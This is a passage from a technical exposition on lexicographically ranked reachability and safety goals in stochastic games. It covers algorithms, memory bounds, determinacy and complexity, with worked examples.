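where the sum runs over all y in Y. If all weights are 1, this is the ordinary probability of reaching Y. Whatever happens after the first arrival has no effect on the payment.

Any solver for ordinary reachability can handle such an objective after a small change to the game:

1. Turn every state y of Y into a sink.
2. Add a state y′ in front of each y, and redirect to y′ all moves that lead to y.
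3. From y′, let the token move to y with probability g(y) and to a new losing sink otherwise.

If v has weight 1/2, for example, a token moving to v now passes through v′ first and reaches v only half the time. The probability of reaching Y in the changed game equals the expected payoff in the original game. A play that would start at a vertex y in Y starts at y′ instead.

To use this for ranked goals, suppose the last goal is Safe(Tₙ) and all reachability goals rank above all safety goals. We give each state y of F the weight g(y) = vₙ(y), the best safety entry available from y. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that replacing Safe(Tₙ) with Reach(g) leaves every lex-value unchanged.

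This holds because every lex-optimal strategy reaches F almost surely, so we can split the probability of safety according to where the token first enters F. The token cannot visit Tₙ before entering F. Tₙ contains only sinks, and every sink belongs to F because it is either in a reachability target or has value 0 for all reachability goals. If the token first enters F at y, the best probability of safety from there is vₙ(y). Summing these values, each weighted by the probability of first entering F at y, gives the expected payoff of Reach(g).

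Safe(Tₙ) and Reach(g) differ only on plays that never reach F. Such a play is worth 1 for Safe(Tₙ) but 0 for Reach(g), so under Reach(g) Max no longer gains anything by avoiding F forever.

In the eight-state game, the weights are 1 for s, 0 for t, 0 for u, 1/2 for v and 1 for w. At r, gambling leads to t or u and yields ½·0 + ½·0 = 0. Hedging leads to t or v and yields ½·0 + ½·½ = 1/4. Returning forever yields 0. Max therefore hedges, and the second entry at r is 1/4.

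### The algorithm step by step

Computing the weights still requires the values of vₙ on the final set F. The natural method gives these correctly, because Max has no reachability goal left to neglect inside F. Its values can be wrong only outside F. The algorithm of Chatterjee and colleagues therefore solves each safety goal twice, first to find the weights and then to find the best way into F.

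It starts with the whole game and an arbitrary strategy for Max, which it stores and gradually improves. For each goal i, in order of importance, it does the following:

1. **Solve goal i in the current game.** The solver returns a value for each state and a memoryless deterministic strategy for Max, which we call the *direct strategy*.
2. **If goal i is a safety goal, solve it again with weights.** The algorithm computes F₍<i₎ from the entries it has already found and uses the values from step 1 as weights on this set. It then solves Reach(g), whose values replace those from step 1. We call the resulting strategy the *approach strategy*.
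3. **Delete actions.** In each state, the algorithm keeps only the actions whose average of the new values is best for the state's owner. The remaining game is the one it uses for the next goal.
4. **Record the values** as the ith entries of the lex-values.
5. **Update the stored strategy.** For a reachability goal, the algorithm copies the direct strategy in states with a positive value and keeps the stored choice elsewhere. For a safety goal, it copies the direct strategy inside F₍<i₎ and the approach strategy outside.

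The solver can be any exact method for single goals, such as strategy iteration. It must be exact because step 3 tests whether actions are equally good.

The rule for reachability goals in step 5 preserves Max's progress on earlier goals. If the value for the current goal is 0 in one of Max's states, all remaining actions there are equally good for this goal. The solver may return any of them, including one that keeps play in a cycle forever. The algorithm therefore keeps the stored strategy, which already reaches what the earlier goals require.

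From a state with positive value, the direct strategy reaches either the new target or a state of value 0, where the player switches to the stored strategy. The direct strategy uses only actions that are optimal for the earlier goals, because the algorithm has deleted all others, so pursuing the new target does not lower the values of the earlier goals.

#### The eight-state game

The table shows all the values that the algorithm computes for the example.

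| State | Goal 1: Reach({s, t}) | Safe({t, u}) after pruning | Weight | Goal 2: Reach(g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1/2 | 1 | none | 1/4 |
| q | 1/2 | 1 | none | 1/4 |
| r | 1/2 | 1 | none | 1/4 |
| s | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| t | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| v | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| w | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the first goal, the direct strategy must leave the loop at r, but the solver may choose either gambling or hedging because both reach t with probability 1/2. Suppose it chooses gambling. The algorithm stores this choice and deletes Min's action *concede* at p.

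For the second goal, the first call to the solver gives p, q and r the value 1, and its direct strategy returns forever. The algorithm does not use these three values because p, q and r lie outside the final set. It calls the solver again with the values of the other five states as weights. The second call gives r the value 1/4, and the approach strategy hedges. The algorithm then replaces the stored choice at r with hedging and deletes gambling, which has value 0.

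Returning to q remains allowed after this round too, because q also has value 1/4. The final game therefore still contains the loop, so Max needs the stored strategy, not just the remaining actions, to know how to play.

Combining the columns for the two goals gives the lex-values, such as (1/2, 1/4) for p, q and r, and (0, 1/2) for v.

#### A missing check

The update for safety goals needs a small correction. Outside F₍<i₎, the published algorithm always copies the approach strategy, even where the value of Reach(g) is 0. In those states, the approach strategy may either circle forever or enter the final set, because both are equally good.

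This happens in the eight-state game if we remove the action *hedge*. Max can then leave the loop only by gambling, which leads to states of weight 0. The algorithm correctly computes the lex-value (1/2, 0) for r. But for Reach(g), gambling and returning are both worth 0, so the solver may output returning. If the algorithm stores that action, Max gets (0, 1) instead of (1/2, 0).

To fix this, the algorithm should make the same check that it already makes for reachability goals. If the value is 0 outside F₍<i₎, it should keep the stored choice, which is known to enter the final set.

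#### The number of calls to the solver

The algorithm calls the solver once for each reachability goal and twice for each safety goal. If m of the n goals are safety goals, it makes n + m calls. It makes three calls for the eight-state game.

Some of these calls are unnecessary. If no reachability goal ranks above a safety goal, F₍<i₎ contains all states, so Max receives the weight immediately and the second call only reproduces the values of the first. The other second calls add to the game at most one state for each state of F₍<i₎, plus one losing sink.

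### When safety ranks first

The algorithm stops Max from circling when Max should pursue a reachability goal. Min can have the same problem, since Min must move the token to an unsafe state to violate a safety goal, and Min's locally optimal actions may not take it there.

In the game with the state *bend*, the first goal is Safe({crashed}). Its value at bend is 1/2, because Min can go. Waiting leads back to bend, so it is also worth 1/2, and the algorithm keeps both actions. For the second goal, Reach({arrived}), Min now waits forever and keeps the probability at 0. The algorithm returns (1/2, 0), but the lex-value is (1/2, 1/2). It combines the first entry of going with the second entry of waiting, just as the natural method combined two strategies of Max.

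This matters in practice because the designer of a car would usually rank avoiding a crash above arriving. With one safety goal followed by one reachability goal, any error in the second entry makes it too low, because the algorithm lets Min use all the replies that are best for the first goal and possibly some that are not.

An entry that is too low can still lead to the wrong strategy. Suppose Max first chooses between two roads. The left road leads to bend. On the right road the car crashes with probability 1/2, arrives with probability 1/4 and is otherwise stranded.

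| Road | True lex-value | Result of the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| left | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 0) |
| right | (1/2, 1/4) | (1/2, 1/4) |

The lex-optimal strategy takes the left road, but the algorithm takes the right one. A designer who wants a guaranteed minimum for each goal might also prefer the right road, since Min can prevent arrival on the left road by waiting. But that criterion differs from the lex-value.

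If all safety goals rank above all reachability goals, we exchange the players, as we do for a single safety goal. We swap the players' states and turn every Safe(T) into Reach(T) and every Reach(T) into Safe(T). The reachability goals now come first, so we can run the algorithm and subtract each entry of the result from 1.

After the exchange, Max owns bend and the goals are Reach({crashed}) and Safe({arrived}). The first goal has value 1/2. The final set is {arrived, crashed}, with weight 0 for arrived and 1 for crashed. Going gives 1/2 and waiting gives 0, so the second entry is also 1/2. Subtracting each entry from 1 gives the correct lex-value, (1/2, 1/2). If we also want a strategy for the original Max, the solver has to return optimal strategies for Min, because the two players have swapped roles.

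The exchange does not help with every list. For example, if a safety goal comes between two reachability goals, the exchanged list has a reachability goal between two safety goals. A game can then contain some states where Max must not circle and others where Min must not, so the algorithm may fail both before and after the exchange. The single weighted payoff mentioned above also covers these lists.

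## Games that continue after a target is visited

An absorbing objective fits a game that is effectively over once the token enters a target, but many tasks continue after that. A robot that has fetched a parcel still has to deliver it, and a car that has scraped a kerb can still reach its destination. If the token can leave a target, a single play can meet or violate several goals one after another. The best action in a state may then depend on which target sets the token has already visited.

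### Why Max needs memory

The game below follows an example by Chatterjee and colleagues. Max's first goal is Reach({q}) and the second is Reach({r}).

| State | Who chooses | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Max | attempt | q |
| p | Max | detour | r |
| q | Min | hold | q |
| q | Min | release | p |
| r | nobody (one action) | | p |

Suppose play starts at p. If Max always attempts, the token goes straight to q and Min holds it there, which gives (1, 0). If Max always takes the detour, the token alternates between p and r forever, which gives (0, 1). Max can do better by taking the detour once and attempting on the next visit to p. The token then visits r, returns to p and goes to q, so Max meets both goals (1, 1).

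This strategy takes two different actions at p, so it needs memory. It also meets the less important goal first. The ranking determines which goal Max should give up if the goals conflict, and here they don't conflict as long as Max visits r before q.

Randomization cannot fully replace memory in this game. Suppose Max takes the detour with probability x on every visit to p, and attempts otherwise. If x is less than 1, the token reaches q almost surely but visits r beforehand only with probability x, so Max gets (1, x). If x equals 1, Max gets (0, 1). Memoryless strategies can therefore get arbitrarily close to (1, 1), but none attains it.

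### Stages

We call a goal *open* until the token first visits its target set. That visit permanently settles the goal, meeting it if it is a reachability goal and violating it if it is a safety goal. A *stage* is the copy of the game played while a particular set of goals is open. Its objective lists those goals in their original order.

A game with n goals has at most 2ⁿ − 1 stages, one for each non-empty set of open goals. Once every goal is settled, the players' choices no longer matter. The three-state game has three stages: both goals are open, only Reach({q}) is open, or only Reach({r}) is open.

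A settled goal never becomes open again, so play never returns to an earlier stage. We can therefore solve the stages backwards, starting with those that have a single open goal. When we come to a stage with several open goals, we already know the lex-values of every stage that can follow it.

Let U be the union of the target sets of the open goals. The current stage ends when the token first enters U. If it enters at s, all goals whose target sets contain s are settled, and a new stage begins at s with the others. For each goal i that is still open in this new stage, let uᵢ(s) be its entry in the new stage's lex-value at s. We then give s the weight

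- gᵢ(s) = 1 if s is in Tᵢ;
- gᵢ(s) = uᵢ(s) if s is not in Tᵢ and goal i is Reach(Tᵢ);
- gᵢ(s) = 1 − uᵢ(s) if s is not in Tᵢ and goal i is Safe(Tᵢ).

In all three cases, gᵢ(s) is the probability that the token visits Tᵢ at s or later if both players continue lex-optimally. For a reachability goal Max wants this probability to be high, and for a safety goal Max wants it to be low. We therefore replace each Reach(Tᵢ) by the quantified reachability objective Reach(gᵢ), which pays the weight on first arrival in U. We replace each Safe(Tᵢ) by its counterpart Safe(gᵢ), defined by

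P(Safe(gᵢ)) = 1 − P(Reach(gᵢ)).

Since only the first arrival counts, we can treat every state of U as a sink. Apart from the weights, the stage then has an absorbing objective, and we can solve it with the methods of the previous section.

Suppose both goals are open in the three-state game. If the token enters q, only Reach({r}) remains open, and Min prevents it by holding, so the weights at q are (1, 0). If the token enters r, only Reach({q}) remains open, and Max can achieve it by returning to p and attempting, so the weights at r are (1, 1). Max should therefore take the detour.

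### Replacing the future by its value

The weights reduce everything that may happen after the stage to a few numbers. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that this leaves the lex-value unchanged. Their proof splits the probability of a goal according to the history h up to the first visit to U. For a reachability goal,

P(Reach(Tᵢ)) = Σ P(h) · P(Reach(Tᵢ) after h).

Plays that never enter U contribute nothing to this sum. They fail every open reachability goal and meet every open safety goal, consistent with the definitions of Reach(gᵢ) and Safe(gᵢ).

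After a history h, both players can choose their actions independently of what they would have done after any other history. What they can achieve depends only on the state s where h ends and the goals still open, and s determines which goals are open. So any two histories that end in the same state have the same lex-value.

The players cannot gain by coordinating what they do after different histories, because averaging preserves the lexicographic order. If we replace a vector that has positive probability in an average with a lexicographically larger one, the average becomes lexicographically larger too. Max and Min therefore both do best to play lex-optimally after every history. The result is the average of the later lex-values, weighted by the probabilities of entering U at each state, which is what the quantified objectives compute.

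Other ways of combining goals lack this property. Suppose Max only had to keep the probability of the first goal at 0.6 or more while maximizing the probability of the second. If one history made the first goal very likely, Max could neglect that goal after another history. The best continuation would then depend on histories that did not happen, so a single value for each state would not be enough.

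### The algorithm for general targets

Chatterjee and colleagues turn this reduction into a recursive algorithm. Given a list of goals, it does the following:

1. **Check for a single goal.** If the list has only one goal, call a single-goal solver and return the result.
2. **Solve the later stages.** For every state s in U, remove the goals whose target sets contain s and apply the whole algorithm to the rest of the list.
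3. **Compute the weights** gᵢ(s) from the lex-values of these later stages.
4. **Solve the current stage.** Apply the algorithm for absorbing objectives to the list of quantified objectives. This gives the lex-values and a memoryless deterministic strategy for the stage.
5. **Join the strategies.** Follow the strategy from step 4 until the token first enters U at some state s, then switch to the strategy found in step 2 for the stage that begins there.

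The recursion ends because step 2 always removes at least one goal. If s lies in all the target sets, no goals remain and all weights at s are 1.

The token can settle the same goals in different orders, so the same stage can come up many times in step 2. The algorithm stores the solution of each stage and reuses it. A stored solution covers all states, so it applies wherever the token enters the stage. With ten goals, there are at most 1,023 stages to solve. If each target set has a state that belongs to no other target set, a recursion without stored solutions would make more than six million calls, at least one for every order in which up to nine goals can be settled.

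Each goal is open in 2ⁿ⁻¹ of the possible stages. In each stage, the absorbing algorithm calls the single-goal solver once for each open reachability goal and twice for each open safety goal. If m of the n goals are safety goals, the total is therefore at most (n + m)·2ⁿ⁻¹ calls.

Many games have fewer stages. For example, if T₁ is contained in T₂, visiting T₁ settles both goals, so no stage has only the second goal open. With an absorbing objective, every later stage takes place in a sink and is trivial.

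Like the absorbing algorithm, Step 4 can return entries that are too low when a safety goal ranks above a reachability goal. Such an error spreads, because a wrong value in a later stage becomes a wrong weight in an earlier one. The problem does not arise if all reachability goals rank above all safety goals in the original list, because removing goals does not change the order of the others. Otherwise, we use the earlier remedies. We exchange the players if all safety goals rank first, and solve each stage through the single weighted payoff if the two types are mixed.

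### A game with chance

We now make the attempt in the three-state game uncertain. From p, the attempt leads to q with probability 1/2, to r with probability 1/4, and to a new sink, *lost*, with probability 1/4. Everything else stays the same, and the goals are again Reach({q}) and Reach({r}).

**Only Reach({q}) is open.** The token has already visited r. Since r leads back to p, the two states have the same value, and the one-step equation for p is

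v(p) = max{ 1/2 + (1/4)·v(p), v(p) }.

Every number from 2/3 to 1 solves this equation. The value is the least solution, so p and r both have value 2/3. To achieve it, Max must attempt, since repeated detours never lead to q.

**Only Reach({r}) is open.** The token has already visited q. Max can take the detour from p, so p has value 1. But q has value 0 because Min can keep the token there.

**Both goals are open.** The weights are (1, 0) at q and (2/3, 1) at r. The sink *lost* yields (0, 0). Max compares

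- attempt: ½·(1, 0) + ¼·(2/3, 1) + ¼·(0, 0) = (2/3, 1/4);
- detour: (2/3, 1).

The actions tie on the first goal, and the detour is better on the second. The table collects the results.

| State | Only Reach({q}) open | Only Reach({r}) open | Weights | Lex-value with both open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 2/3 | 1 | none | (2/3, 1) |
| q | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| r | 2/3 | 1 | (2/3, 1) | (2/3, 1) |
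| lost | 0 | 0 | none | (0, 0) |

The joined strategy takes the detour at p until the token has visited r, and attempts from then on. It also covers the stage in which only Reach({r}) is open. If play starts at q and Min releases the token, Max takes the detour. A lex-optimal Min would never release the token, but the strategy has to specify a move for that case.

Max prefers to take the detour first only because it does not lower the probability of achieving the first goal. Suppose the token gets lost with probability 0.001 on the way from r back to p. Taking the detour first is then worth about (0.6658, 1), while attempting at once is worth about (0.6664, 0.25). The immediate attempt is now lexicographically better, so Max gives up a guaranteed visit to r to raise the probability of the first goal by 0.0007. Max also no longer needs memory, because "always attempt" is lex-optimal.

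#### The same game with a safety goal

To illustrate the third line of the weight formula, we reuse the game with a safe return from r and replace the second goal with Safe({r}). Max now wants to reach q and, as a second priority, never to visit r.

If the token has visited r, the safety goal is violated and only Reach({q}) remains. We have already solved this stage, in which r has value 2/3.

If the token has visited q, only Safe({r}) remains, and holding the token at q would now help Max. Min therefore releases it. Back at p, Max attempts, since the detour leads straight to r. The attempt returns the token to q with probability 1/2 and loses it with probability 1/4, which counts as safe. Hence

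v(p) = (1/2)·v(q) + 1/4 and v(q) = v(p),

so both states are worth 1/2.

With both goals open, the second weight is now the probability of a violation, so the weights are (1, 1 − 1/2) = (1, 1/2) at q and (2/3, 1) at r. An attempt reaches q with total probability 1/2 + (1/4)·(2/3) = 2/3 and violates the safety goal with probability (1/2)·(1/2) + (1/4)·1 = 1/2, so it is worth (2/3, 1 − 1/2) = (2/3, 1/2). The detour is worth (2/3, 0), so Max attempts, and the lex-value of p is (2/3, 1/2).

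### How much memory is enough

A controller that follows the joined strategy only needs to track which goals are open. It can do this with n bits, one per goal, changing a bit when the token first enters the corresponding target set. Within each stage it uses a memoryless deterministic strategy, which exists for every ranking. It needs no memory state once all goals are settled, so deterministic strategies with 2ⁿ − 1 memory states are enough for a game of any size.

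Some games need fewer memory states. In the game with chance, Max makes the same choice at p whether both goals are open or only Reach({r}) is, so two states suffice instead of three. But Chatterjee and colleagues show that the number of states sufficient for all games cannot be lowered. They use a result from *The surprising complexity of generalized reachability games* (Fijalkow and Horn, 2010) about games without chance in which one player must visit all of n target sets.

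#### A game that needs all the memory

Their example has the shape of a flower and goes back to earlier work by Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn. Min owns the heart of the flower and chooses one of n petals. At petal i, Max has two options:

- *collect*: visit a state of Tᵢ and return to the heart;
- *finish*: move to a sink that belongs to every target set except Tᵢ.

Max can always visit all n target sets by collecting the first time Min chooses a given petal and finishing the second time. If Min has not repeated a petal after n choices, Max has already visited every target set. The lex-value at the heart is therefore (1, …, 1) under any ranking, and a lex-optimal strategy must meet every goal with probability 1.

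For n = 2, Max has to distinguish three situations at the heart: no petal collected, only petal 1 collected, or only petal 2 collected. To show that two memory states are too few, we look at the petals where Max would finish if Min chose them next. In each memory state they form a set, which we call the *finishing set*. Max needs memory states with the finishing sets ∅, {1} and {2}, because Min wins if any of them is missing:

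- **∅ is missing.** Max would finish at some petal right from the start. Min chooses that petal, and Max finishes without ever visiting its target set.
- **{1} is missing.** Min chooses petal 2 whenever Max would finish there, and petal 1 otherwise. In the second case the finishing set does not contain 2 and is not {1}, so it is empty and Max collects at petal 1. Either this goes on forever or Max eventually finishes at petal 2. The token never visits T₂ in either case.
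- **{2} is missing.** Min does the same with the petals exchanged.

Two memory states give at most two finishing sets, so at least one of the three is missing. Fijalkow and Horn extend the argument to n petals by using every set of petals except the full one, which gives a lower bound of 2ⁿ − 1 memory states. Randomized actions do not help Max, because if we count a petal as finishing whenever Max finishes there with positive probability, the same replies by Min make Max miss a target with positive probability.

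The lower bound holds for memory as Fijalkow and Horn define it, where the next memory state depends only on the current one and the latest move. Chatterjee and colleagues define a memory class as a set of histories after which the strategy acts the same way. Under that definition, two classes would suffice for any number of petals, one for histories in which Min has just chosen a new petal and one for those in which Min has just repeated a petal. But a controller with only two memory states could not track which class the current history belongs to.

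#### Smaller targets and the opponent's memory

The flower needs target sets of n states each. Bose, Fijalkow and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Reachability Games*, show that n memory states are enough if each target set is a single state, again in games without chance where Max can visit all of them. When Max reaches a target, Max knows exactly where the token is, whatever Min did on the way. Max can therefore visit the targets in a fixed order and remember only which one comes next. In the original three-state game, this order is r, then q. With two states per target set, Max already needs exponential memory in some games, with 2^(⌊n/2⌋+1) − 1 memory states, or 63 for ten goals.

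Min has an easier task in these unranked games because it only has to keep the token out of one target set. A strategy that wins for Min after the token has visited certain targets also wins if the token has visited only some of them. Min can therefore treat some unvisited targets as visited, which lets it merge memory states. Bose and colleagues show that with n goals, Min needs at most n choose ⌊n/2⌋ memory states, which is 252 for ten goals, compared with 1,023 for Max.

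A small example in *Lower Bounds on Adam's Memory in Generalized Reachability Games with Target Sets* (Neider, 2026) shows that Min still needs some memory. Max first moves the token to a state in T₁ or T₂, and Min must then move it to another state in T₁ or T₂. Min wins only by choosing the same set as Max, which takes two memory states.

This advantage disappears in ranked games because Min tries to spoil every goal, in order of importance. If we swap the players in the flower game and replace each Reach(Tᵢ) with Safe(Tᵢ), Min has to visit all n target sets and needs 2ⁿ − 1 memory states.

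## Determinacy and computational complexity

In the definition of the lex-value, Max commits to a strategy first and Min replies. Fishburn's coin game shows that ranked payoffs can make this order matter. In turn-based games with reachability and safety goals it makes no difference. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that these games are determined, which means that for every ranked objective and every starting state

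sup over σ of inf over τ of P(Ω) = inf over τ of sup over σ of P(Ω),

where all suprema and infima refer to the lexicographic order. A controller that plays lex-optimally therefore loses nothing if its adversary learns the strategy in advance.

The theorem for a single goal does not cover this case directly because it compares numbers, not lists. Chatterjee and colleagues handle this by solving one goal after another. A shorter method, which works for every ranking, is to turn the whole list into one number.

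### One payoff for the whole list

Suppose first that the objective is absorbing. We choose a small positive number e and let Max maximize

W = P(Ω₁) + e·P(Ω₂) + e²·P(Ω₃) + … + eⁿ⁻¹·P(Ωₙ).

This is the expected payoff if a play earns 1 for meeting the first goal, e for meeting the second, and so on. In the eight-state game, the goals are Reach({s, t}) and Safe({t, u}). A play earns 1 + e if it ends in s, 1 in t, 0 in u and e in w. A play that circles between q and r forever also earns e, because it never enters t or u.

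We can express the same payoff as a long-run average of rewards. Max receives the total weight of the safety goals on every move outside the target sinks, and the total weight of the goals that a target sink meets on every move in that sink. The average reward per move then approaches the payoff of the play. By Liggett and Lippman's theorem on long-run averages, such a game is determined, and each player has a memoryless deterministic strategy that is optimal from every state.

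It remains to compare W with the lexicographic order. There are finitely many pairs of memoryless deterministic strategies, and each pair produces one vector of probabilities from each starting state. Let d be the smallest nonzero difference in any one entry between two vectors with the same starting state.

Now let x and y be two of these vectors, with x lexicographically larger, and let i be the first position where they differ. Entry i gives x an advantage of at least eⁱ⁻¹·d in W. The later entries can take back less than

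eⁱ + eⁱ⁺¹ + eⁱ⁺² + … = eⁱ⁻¹ · e/(1 − e).

So x also has the larger W if e/(1 − e) is at most d, which holds whenever e ≤ d/2. For every such e, W orders the vectors lexicographically, and a memoryless deterministic strategy is optimal for W exactly when it is lex-optimal.

Let σ\* and τ\* be memoryless deterministic strategies that are optimal for W at every such e, and let v\* be the vector they produce together. Suppose some strategy τ for Min, perhaps with memory or randomness, gave a vector y lexicographically smaller than v\* against σ\*. For small enough e, y would then have a smaller W than v\*, but σ\* guarantees at least the W of v\*. So no such τ exists, and by the same argument Max cannot beat v\* against τ\*. Max can guarantee v\* by committing first, and Min can hold Max to v\* by committing first, so the game is determined.

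The argument extends to games that continue after the token visits a target. We pair each state with a set of open goals and let the token move on these pairs. On every move, Max receives the weights of the reachability goals already met and of the safety goals not yet violated. These rewards change at most n times during a play and then stay constant, so their long-run average is again the payoff of the play. The rest of the proof is the same.

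This proof fails for Fishburn's coin game, where the players must randomize. They can vary their probabilities continuously, so there is no smallest difference d. With weights 1 and e, player 2's best strategy is to show heads with probability (1 − e)/2, which changes with every e. As e shrinks, this strategy approaches showing heads with probability 1/2, against which player 1 gets (1/2, 1).

### How small e has to be

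At state r of the eight-state game, hedging gives (1/2, 1/4), gambling gives (1/2, 0) and returning forever gives (0, 1). The table shows W for three choices of e.

| e | Hedge | Gamble | Return forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.675 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Hedging is lex-optimal, and it also has the largest W when e is below 2/3. At e = 0.7, Max prefers to circle forever and gives up the more important goal entirely. The smallest difference between entries in this game is d = 1/4, so the general argument guarantees only that values of e up to 1/8 are safe.

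Other games need a far smaller e. Suppose Max can either bet on ten heads in a row, which meets the first goal with probability 1/1024, or settle for meeting the second goal with certainty. The vectors are (1/1024, 0) and (0, 1), so the bet is lex-optimal. But with e = 0.001, the bet earns about 0.00098 and settling earns 0.001, so settling earns more. With twenty tosses, e would have to be less than one in a million.

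The required e can thus shrink exponentially as the game grows, but we can still write it with polynomially many digits. Once both players fix memoryless deterministic strategies, the probabilities solve a system of linear equations. Cramer's rule then bounds their denominators by a number D whose digit count is polynomial in the size of the game. Two different fractions with denominators up to D differ by at least 1/D², so e = 1/(2D²) always works. A solver for W must use exact arithmetic, though. With ten goals and e equal to one in a million, the last goal has weight 10⁻⁵⁴, and a program that rounds to sixteen digits would round this away when adding it to a weight of 1.

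### Goals without a ranking

Instead of ranking the goals, a designer might require a minimum probability for each of them simultaneously. Chen, Forejt, Kwiatkowska, Simaitis and Wiltsche showed in 2013 that determinacy then fails. A game with one coin toss is a counterexample.

| State | Who chooses | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| start | nobody | left with probability 1/2, right 1/2 |
| left | Max | A or B |
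| right | Min | A or B |

A and B are sinks. Max has to reach A with probability at least 1/2 and B with probability at least 1/2.

Suppose Max commits first and picks A at *left* with probability a. If Min always picks A at *right*, the token reaches B with probability (1 − a)/2, which is enough only if a = 0. If Min always picks B, the token reaches A with probability a/2, which is enough only if a = 1. Since a cannot be both 0 and 1, Min can defeat every strategy of Max.

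If Min commits first and picks A with probability q, Max can pick A with probability 1 − q. The token then reaches each sink with probability 1/2. So Max can also defeat every strategy of Min, and neither player has a strategy that wins against all replies.

Even though the players take turns, Max's best choice at *left* depends on what Min would have done at *right*. Ranking the goals removes this dependence. If Reach(A) ranks above Reach(B), Max picks A, Min picks B, and the result is (1/2, 1/2) regardless of who commits first.

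#### Deciding and approximating

In the coin game, if Max picks A with probability a, Max secures A with probability a/2 and B with probability (1 − a)/2. Max can therefore guarantee two required minimums exactly when they add up to at most 1/2. Nobody knows how to compute this boundary exactly for games in general. Graf, Lin and Majumdar (2026) report in *Solving Qualitative Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* that the decision problem left open in 2023 is still open. Chen and colleagues proved that no algorithm can solve the problem when the players may not randomize.

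The approximation method that Ashok and colleagues published in 2020 for reachability goals does not solve the decision problem, because the required minimums may lie exactly on the boundary of what Max can guarantee. In the coin game, Max can guarantee 1/4 for each sink. An approximation could show that Max can guarantee 0.2499 and cannot guarantee 0.2501, but no finite precision would give the answer for 1/4.

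#### Certain and possible goals

The problem is easier if we only ask whether a goal is met almost surely or with positive probability. Randomization then makes some combinations of goals easy to handle. Suppose Max needs a positive chance of meeting each of several goals. If Max has a suitable strategy for each goal, Max can pick one of these strategies at random at the start, which gives each goal a positive chance. If Max lacks such a strategy for some goal, Min can concentrate on that goal. Graf and colleagues use this argument to prove that such games are determined.

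The roles are reversed if Max has to reach at least one of several targets almost surely, meaning that some particular target must be reached with probability 1. If Max cannot do this for any single target, Min has a spoiling strategy for each of them and can choose among these at random. It is therefore enough to check each target separately, and Winkler and Weininger showed in 2021 that this takes polynomial time. If Max and Min have to play deterministically, the problem is PSPACE-hard, or at least as hard as every problem solvable with polynomial memory.

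Graf and colleagues also let designers combine such conditions with "and" and "or".

| Conditions on the goals | Determined? | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| almost sure and positive probability, joined only by "and" or only by "or" | yes | PSPACE-complete |
| only almost sure, or only positive probability, joined by both | yes | PSPACE-complete |
| almost sure and positive probability, joined by both | no | at least NEXPTIME-hard |

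A problem is *PSPACE-complete* if it can be solved with polynomial memory and is among the hardest such problems. NEXPTIME contains the problems for which a computer can check an exponentially long proof of a positive answer in exponential time.

The coin game illustrates the last row's failure of determinacy. Suppose Max wins if the token reaches A almost surely, if it reaches B almost surely, or if Min uses both of its options at *right* with positive probability. If Max commits first, Min can win by deterministically picking a sink that Max doesn't always pick. If Min commits first, Max wins automatically if Min randomizes, and can otherwise win by copying Min's choice.

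The lower bound for these mixed conditions comes from formulas in which each variable may depend only on specified other variables. In a game, this corresponds to choices in separate branches that must be compatible even though no play visits both branches. Graf and colleagues do not know whether the general mixed problem is decidable. The problem is decidable and NEXPTIME-complete if the conditions leave out "stay safe with positive probability".

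Ranked goals overlap with this work in one case. The lex-value is (1, …, 1) exactly when Max can almost surely satisfy the conjunction of all the goals, so deciding whether the lex-value is (1, …, 1) is PSPACE-complete.

### How hard it is to compute a lex-value

For ranked goals, the usual decision problem is whether the lex-value of a given state is at least a given vector x of fractions. Its difficulty depends mainly on the number of goals and on whether play effectively stops at a target.

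| Ranked objective | Bounds by Chatterjee and colleagues | Bounds explained below |
|---|---|---|
| absorbing, any number of goals | NP ∩ coNP | P |
| general targets, fixed number of goals | NP ∩ coNP | P |
| general targets, any number of goals | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME ∩ coNEXPTIME | PSPACE-complete |

P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. A problem is in NP if every positive answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every negative answer has such a proof.

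#### Short proofs of both answers

For an absorbing objective, a memoryless deterministic lex-optimal strategy of Max can serve as a certificate that the lex-value is at least x. To check it, we fix the strategy, which leaves a Markov decision process for Min, and use linear programming to find the reply that minimizes W. We then compute the probability of each goal and compare the result with x. The check takes polynomial time because e has polynomially many digits.

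If the lex-value is less than x, the proof is a lex-optimal strategy of Min, which we check by finding Max's best reply. This step relies on determinacy, because without it Min might have an answer to each strategy of Max but no single strategy that keeps Max's value below x.

With general targets, a strategy must also specify an action for each of the 2ⁿ sets of open goals, so the proof may have to list up to 2ⁿ actions for each state. If n is fixed, this is a constant factor and the problem stays in NP ∩ coNP. If n can grow, the proof may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check, which gives the bound NEXPTIME ∩ coNEXPTIME.

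#### Single-goal games in polynomial time

For absorbing objectives and for a fixed number of goals, the bound of Chatterjee and colleagues matches the bound then known for a single goal. In 2023 they wrote that it was still a major open problem whether single-goal games are in P. The fastest algorithms then known were randomized, and their expected running time grew roughly exponentially with the square root of the number of states.

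This changed in the autumn of 2026. On October 6, as Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, reported the next morning, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 open problems. An unreleased OpenAI model had produced them. The guide *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists among them quasipolynomial algorithms for three kinds of games:

- *stochastic games*;
- *mean-payoff games*, in which the players compete over a long-run average;
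- *parity games*, in which the numbers that a play visits infinitely often decide the winner.

A running time is *quasipolynomial* if its exponent grows like a power of the logarithm of the input size N. An example is N^(log₂ N), which is about 10³⁰ for N = 1000, whereas 2^N is about 10³⁰¹. Researchers found a quasipolynomial algorithm for parity games in 2017, but its methods did not extend to mean-payoff games. Stochastic games are the most general of the three, because parity games reduce in polynomial time to mean-payoff games, which in turn reduce in polynomial time to stochastic games.

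A polynomial-time algorithm followed within two months. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, lists one that finds an optimal strategy in a zero-sum stochastic game with perfect information. Perfect information means that the players never choose at the same time and always know the state, so these games are turn-based and the algorithm puts the single-goal problem in P.

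#### What this means for ranked goals

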